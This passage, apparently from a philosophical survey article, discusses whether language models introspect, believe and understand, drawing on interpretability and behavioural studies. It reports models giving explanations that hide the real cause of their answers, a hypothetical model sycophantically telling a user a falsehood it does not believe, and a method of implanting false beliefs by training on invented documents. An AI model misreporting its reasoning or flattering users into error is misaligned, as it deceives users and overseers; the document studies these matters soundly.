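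*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the model Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts through features in the layers just after the injection. These features respond to many different concepts and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing an injection and identifying it. The findings also show that the process is more complex than checking the size of the numbers, but that is not enough to meet Singh and colleagues' stronger requirement.

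The same study suggests that the ability comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported injections on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not an injection had occurred. Afterwards it gave no false alarms, but at one injection strength it detected only 10.8 per cent of injections. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent.

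Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, likewise found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally answered that there had been no injection, even though its activations carried a clear signal of one. The signal faded in the final layers. After the model received a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms. In Ryle's terms, the model had the capacity to report injections but little tendency to do so. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the capacity to report it.

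### Written reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for what follows. This text may seem to be the model's occurrent thinking. Ryle held that doing a sum on paper is no less mental than doing it silently. If a model works out 17 × 19 by writing "17 × 20 = 340" and then "340 − 17 = 323", the first step seems to be part of how it reached the answer. Because the text is already in sentences, it could serve as a thought log without any probes if it were accurate.

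Chalmers thought that such text is often inaccurate and probably leaves out a lot. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models were then more likely to choose (A) for a new question even when it was wrong, and their explanations gave other reasons for the choice.

Models also take steps that they don't write down. In the same 2025 research that examined addition, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without first writing "Texas", but features for Texas were active as it produced the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model had used the intermediate step to reach its answer.

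Lindsey found that a concept can be active in a model without affecting its text. He asked Claude Opus 4.1 to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums. Its activations pointed more strongly in the direction for aquariums than when he told it not to think about them, although a trace remained in that case too. By the last layer the trace had gone, and the model wrote only the sentence. This shows that a model's text can leave out concepts that are active in it, but it does not show reasoning, since nothing followed from the active concept.

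Written reasoning is more like a person's notes than like an occurrent state. Once the model has written a step, the text stays unchanged while the model computes new activations for each further word. Those computations may or may not use the written step, and researchers can test whether they do by altering it. Suppose a model has written 340 and must next subtract 17. If someone changes 340 to 350 and the model then writes 333, it was relying on that step. If it still writes 323, it either corrected the error or reached the answer in some other way. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2023 and found that models depended on their written steps heavily in some tasks and very little in others.

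## Whether language models believe and understand

If someone asks a current language model for the capital of France, it answers "Paris". It also tells a traveller who wants to see the French parliament to go to Paris, and it corrects a user who thinks the capital is Lyon. Does it believe that Paris is the capital, and does it understand the word "Paris"?

On the inspection view, a language model understands a fact about Paris only if it has an idea of Paris before its mind, so we would first have to decide whether the model is aware of anything. Ryle would judge the model by how much else it is ready to do with the fact, and by this standard it does well. Price would add that it must be able to recognise Paris. A model that handles only text can recognise descriptions of the city, which would hardly have satisfied him, but many models now accept photographs too. Fodor would ask whether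 a stored item that represents Paris helps to produce the model's answers. Searle would say that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

### Belief with an asterisk

On Schwitzgebel's account, belief includes dispositions to feel things, so whether the model believes anything depends partly on whether it is conscious. He expects no agreement about that soon, because every test for consciousness relies on a theory that some experts can reasonably reject. He therefore defined a substitute, belief\*, which requires only dispositions to behave and cognitive dispositions that we can ultimately explain in terms of behaviour. A text-only model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

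- It consistently says so, in these or similar words, when someone asks directly.
- It often says so when the fact bears on something else it is writing, such as advice on where to find an embassy.
- It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies something that plainly follows from it and the model's other beliefs\*.
- When the fact and its other beliefs\* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes that too, or enters a state that makes it likelier to do so later.
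- These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against the fact.

Schwitzgebel deliberately left the conditions vague, like those for being an extravert. In March 2025 he thought that models generally did not meet them. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he found models much more consistent on common knowledge, and thought that the way they handled the fact about Paris was probably enough for belief\*.

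In his view, it is not enough for full belief if the model has no experiences. Most people go for years without feeling anything about the capital of France, but they would feel surprised if they read that the capital had moved, and this disposition is part of their belief even if nothing ever triggers it. A model without experiences has no dispositions of this kind, so it is at best an in-between case of belief.

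Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk in practice. Suppose someone secretly moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room. The robot returns to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. People will naturally say that the robot thought the pills were there, and eventually "thought" may mean just this. Schwitzgebel accepts that this would change the language, and that people would then need other words to ask whether the robot is conscious.

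### Whether answering a question is acting on a belief

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) divided dispositional theories into wide theories, such as Schwitzgebel's, which include dispositions to have conscious experiences, and narrow theories, which do not. In Robert Stalnaker's narrow theory, people believe something if they are disposed to act in ways that would usually satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concluded that some artificial systems have beliefs on any plausible narrow theory, but that if these systems had no experiences, they would be borderline believers on Schwitzgebel's theory.

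Their main examples were language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. In a 2023 simulation that Joon Sung Park and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5, one character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident of the simulated town and asked what they would like to do at the party. Without the goal, these conversations would have little in common. On this account, the agent's beliefs are sentences in its record, which anyone can read.

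A model that only answers questions is harder to interpret. If it answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, we could credit it with the belief that Paris is the capital and a desire to inform us, or with the belief that Lyon is the capital and a desire to mislead us. Both interpretations predict the same answer. Only a wider range of behaviour, such as booking a train to Paris for someone who wants to see the French parliament, favours the first.

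Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), therefore looked for internal states that represent the world and for robust dispositions to act. They found good evidence of such representations. Different theories require a representation to carry information, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection, which for a model is training. Goldstein and Levinstein argued that language models meet all five conditions. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found an example of shared structure when they used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. The model had learned something like a map from text alone.

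Goldstein and Levinstein left the question about action open. Agents that write software divide a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails, and what they believe and want is a natural explanation for this. But users set the agents' goals, and many agents remember nothing from one session to the next. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein considered potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs.

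They suggested two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so a model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next has not changed its mind. The second is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always write what it believes. The second reply needs evidence from inside the model, because otherwise any inconsistency could count as insincerity. The first oddly implies that millions of conversations would each contain a new believer in the same fact about Paris. It seems better to attribute the belief about Paris to the model, whose weights support it in every conversation, and to attribute to the conversation only what the user has added.

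Goldstein and Levinstein also considered the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that nobody can have a belief they are unable to change in response to strong evidence. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but if a user presents good evidence that France has moved its capital to Lyon, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation. They suggested that a model might therefore have occurrent beliefs, in its activations, but no dispositional ones. A dispositional theorist should find this division strange, because the user has temporarily changed the model's dispositions, so that it is ready to answer "Lyon" to many different questions.

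### Quasi-belief

Interpretivists hold that a system believes something if we can make sense of its behaviour by interpreting it as believing that. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers used the same condition to define a new term, "quasi-belief". He took no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, so he could discuss language models without first settling what belief is. The model quasi-believes that Paris is the capital, and if it also quasi-desires to be helpful, we can predict what it will tell the traveller. A model has no quasi-beliefs on subjects where its answers vary too much to interpret, but Chalmers thought that current models were consistent enough to have many. He attributed these quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity that lasts as long as the memory of one conversation, a view that resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply.

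Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objected that the term also applies to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that turned users' statements into questions. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to learn more about the user, yet it doesn't seem to differ from a language model only in degree. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly argued that interpretivism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. The objection is less troubling in the case of Paris, because ELIZA would have answered a question about Paris with another question whatever the right answer was, so there was nothing to interpret as a view about France. But Congdon also thought that philosophers must eventually say whether a quasi-belief is a belief, and that the new term only postpones that question.

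### The case against

Many sceptics argue that we don't need to talk about a language model's beliefs because we already know how the model works. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, quoted the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who called a language model "just a statistical algorithm", and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who compared such systems to autocomplete. On this view, the model writes "Paris" because that is the most likely next word, given the texts it learned from. Shevlin thought such arguments were often too quick, because a system can have both a mechanical and a psychological description. He granted that some mental concepts are "deep", meaning they depend on how a system works, but counted belief and desire among the "shallow" ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would disagree about belief. A sceptic who sides with them still has to say which mechanism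 belief requires and show that language models lack it.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argued more cautiously that we use "belief" primarily to make sense of creatures that learn by interacting with the world and change their behavior as a result. A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan did not deny outright that models have beliefs, and thought the word becomes less misleading as engineers give models more abilities, including cameras and robot bodies. The fact about Paris is an easy case because people also learn it from others rather than by looking.

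In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for a stronger claim with a thought experiment about an octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them. The other islander then describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus can send a plausible reply, but Bender and Koller held that it understands nothing, because it has never encountered a coconut or a rope. Goldstein and Levinstein replied that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things they can't see. The map of cities in a model's activations supports this reply to some extent. But the same map would fit any set of points in the same arrangement, so a sceptic can still ask what makes it a map of France rather than of something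 else.

### Whether the model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argued as follows:

1. Words on a particular occasion have a meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about them.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So what language models produce has no meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagined that Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and take her to mean the sports bat, yet most people would judge that she has said something false. Her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determines what she said. "Paris" is ambiguous too. Paris, Texas, also has an Eiffel Tower, so if a model writes "Paris has an Eiffel Tower", something has to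 determine which city the name refers to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye required only that a speaker's thought about the animal explain why she says "bat", not that she think about her intentions. They gave several reasons why models fail even this test. A model receives text as numbered fragments, which often don't correspond to meaningful units, and a fragment has the same number whatever it means. The model is trained to predict the next fragment, and chance affects which fragment it produces. They concluded that if a model has any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about which fragments tend to follow which.

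The point about numbering holds only for the network's input. In later layers, attention brings in information from the surrounding text, so "Paris" has different activations after a mention of Texas than after a mention of the Seine. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own test is whether such differences explain what the model writes, and Anthropic's experiment with the capital of Texas showed that they can. This seriously weakens the case that the activations couldn't be thoughts, though it doesn't prove that they are. The argument from chance is better, because a model may give contradictory answers to one question, while people who choose among different words are usually expressing the same thought. The model may have no settled meaning when its answers conflict, but this hardly affects a question like what the capital of France is, where nearly all the probability goes to one answer.

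Other critics reject the first premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a speaker can borrow a word's reference from a community. In an example based on theirs, Lucy's only belief about the mathematician Peano is false, but she can still talk about him because she got the name from people who did. Models likewise get "Paris" from people who used it for the city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answered, following Kripke, that the borrower must intend to use the name as others do. Someone who calls a pet aardvark "Napoleon" is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen thought that such an intention would have to be slight, and that nobody had shown that a model couldn't have it.

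Names that a model makes up are a harder case because the model has no earlier use to borrow. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discussed a model that coins a name for part of a diagram. They argued that the simplest explanation of how the model uses the name, and how it would answer further questions, is that it intends the name to apply to that part. This is an interpretivist argument, but they did not claim to have shown that interpretivism is true.

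A model could also have beliefs even if its words meant nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein pointed out that a person who recites French sentences without knowing French still has a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) assessed two general strategies for denying that models have mental states and found neither decisive. It concluded that we have a provisional reason, based on ordinary practice, to credit models with undemanding states such as beliefs, but should be more careful about attributing consciousness to them.

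### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Belief\* and quasi-belief both require fairly steady dispositions, which experiments can test for. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argued that a short exam is a good test of whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

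They formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string of text that counts, rightly or wrongly, as a valid use of the concept on that interpretation, and 0 to all others. The right interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a smallest set of strings *S* such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not everywhere else. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

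They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had given a correct definition, they still made many mistakes in using the concept:

- They wrongly classified examples 27.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.
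- They failed to produce a suitable example 40 per cent of the time.
- They failed to edit an example as instructed 40 per cent of the time.

In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme. The researchers also asked models to judge examples they had produced. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time overall. The rate ranged from 32 per cent for GPT-4o to 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering. Consistency didn't guarantee correctness, since DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2 per cent of the time but got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong.

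These results are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor sign of understanding in models from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers compared the models with people only by giving examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. But people also misapply things they can explain. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Very few people give the correct answer, A and 7. Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that none of their participants solved a puzzle of this kind, while about three-quarters solved one with the same structure about who was old enough to drink beer.

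So a person can know what "if" means and still fail to apply it when the subject is unfamiliar. But most people make similar mistakes on Wason's puzzle, which supports the claim that human errors follow a few patterns. It is easier to say what someone has misunderstood if they keep making the same mistake than if they are right about rhyme in one sentence and wrong in the next.

### Implanted facts

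If a model believes something, the belief should affect how it does tasks that don't mention that belief. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. People have a milder version of this problem. Many who know that Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso can't think of it when asked for the country's capital.

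*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how widely a model applies a new fact by implanting false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. One of the 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers implanted each fact in three ways: stating it in the model's instructions, editing particular weights, or training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Then they gave the model tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. For the cake fact, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing bakery safety rules, and estimating what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

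Editing the weights worked badly. Instructions worked well in ordinary tasks, but the model often gave up the fact under pressure. Training on documents had the deepest effect. The implanted facts influenced the model's estimates on distantly related questions, and they mostly survived when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also survived four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, during which the trained models often argued back.

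This is strong evidence that a fact can affect many of a model's dispositions, much as a belief does. The resistance to argument is harder to assess. It meets the stability requirement in Schwitzgebel's fifth condition, but that condition makes an exception for new evidence, and a believer who ignores sound objections fits Helton's account poorly. However, people also ignore sound objections, and we do not conclude that they have no beliefs.

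The method was less successful with false claims that contradict basic science. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Like Price's Sunday churchgoer, it showed only part of the pattern of belief, and only in some situations. A model trained to treat Lyon as the capital of France might behave similarly, since so much of what it knows about France would conflict with the new claim.

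### Slips on easy questions

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, but they still make surprising mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The questions were chosen to be simple to explain and solve, so that a leading model's failure would be surprising. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

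On a rough calculation, the lower figure seems to come from occasional slips rather than missing concepts. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its slips are independent, it will give four right answers in a row about 0.97⁴ ≈ 89 per cent of the time. If its mistakes all came from a few concepts it lacked, it would always fail on those and always succeed on the rest, and the two scores would be nearly equal. The best models also got at least one right answer in every group when they had four tries. They look like a person who can count but sometimes miscounts, and who in Ryle's terms has the competence along with a liability to slip.

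Visual questions accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This matters most for Price's view, because he considered recognition the minimal manifestation of a concept. A model may be able to say a great deal about Paris and recognise it in most photographs, but current models are least reliable at recognition. People are usually better at recognising things than at describing them, as when a toddler can pick out the mug without steam long before explaining what steam is.

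### When inner evidence and behaviour disagree

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that research on the internal workings of language models supports crediting them with three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when a single feature connects many signs of the same thing. For example, one feature might respond to "Paris", "the French capital" and a photograph of Notre-Dame. A model understands the state of the world when it has linked such features correctly, such as linking Paris to being the capital of France, and can keep track of changes. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and instead produces them with a compact procedure.

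Goldstein and Levinstein described an example of the third kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on a type of addition that works like a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first the network got every sum in its training set right but did badly on new ones, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it had learned a general method, and it then discarded the memorised answers. Someone who tested it only on the training sums would have noticed no change.

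Beckmann and Queloz also stressed that language models run many different mechanisms in parallel. A model could therefore contain a good procedure for rhyme and still choose a word by a shortcut. This would help explain how GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme, break it and then notice the mistake.

Inner evidence may sometimes outweigh a failure of behaviour. Suppose a model tells a user that Lyon is the capital of France while a feature for Paris is active and linked to being the capital. If researchers find that a tendency to agree with the user has overridden this feature, and the model answers "Paris" once they suppress the tendency, it is reasonable to say that the model believed Paris was the capital even when it said Lyon. The model would be like Price's man, who knew that gas explodes but struck a match in a panic. If the feature never affected anything the model did, it would be more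 like a stored sentence that an injury has cut off from the rest of a person's mind, and only someone who thinks storage is enough for belief would call it a belief.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that we should study behaviour first when attributing beliefs to language models. One good reason is that researchers can tell that a feature is for Paris only by checking what activates it and what the model then writes. But a model's activations can also reveal that its good behaviour is shallow. When Slocum and colleagues stated a false fact in a model's instructions, the model used it in its work, yet its activations differed from those for facts it had really learned. Under pressure, it often abandoned the false fact, as its activations suggested it would.

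The table gives each position's likely verdict on the model that answers questions about Paris, and a finding that would change it.

| Position | Verdict on the Paris model | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection view | Undecided, because it depends on awareness | Good evidence that the model is, or is not, aware of anything |
| Ryle | It understands "Paris" about as far as its abilities extend | Failures on ordinary follow-up questions that persist over repeated tries |
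| Price | It has part of the concept | Reliable recognition of Paris in unfamiliar scenes |
| Representational view | It probably has the concept; whether it has the belief depends on what the stored item does | Proof that its answers about Paris have no inner item in common |
| Schwitzgebel | It has belief\*, but at most borderline belief | Evidence of experience, or unstable answers about Paris |
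| Narrow dispositional theories | It believes, if its behaviour serves stable goals | Apparent goals that vanish when the wording changes slightly |
| Chalmers | It has a quasi-belief | Answers too erratic for any interpretation to predict |
| Block | It may be intelligent | The discovery that it works like a look-up table |
| Searle | It understands nothing | Evidence that the machine itself, and not just its program, can produce consciousness |
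| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Its words mean nothing | Evidence that inner states which distinguish meanings, and amount to thoughts, explain its words |
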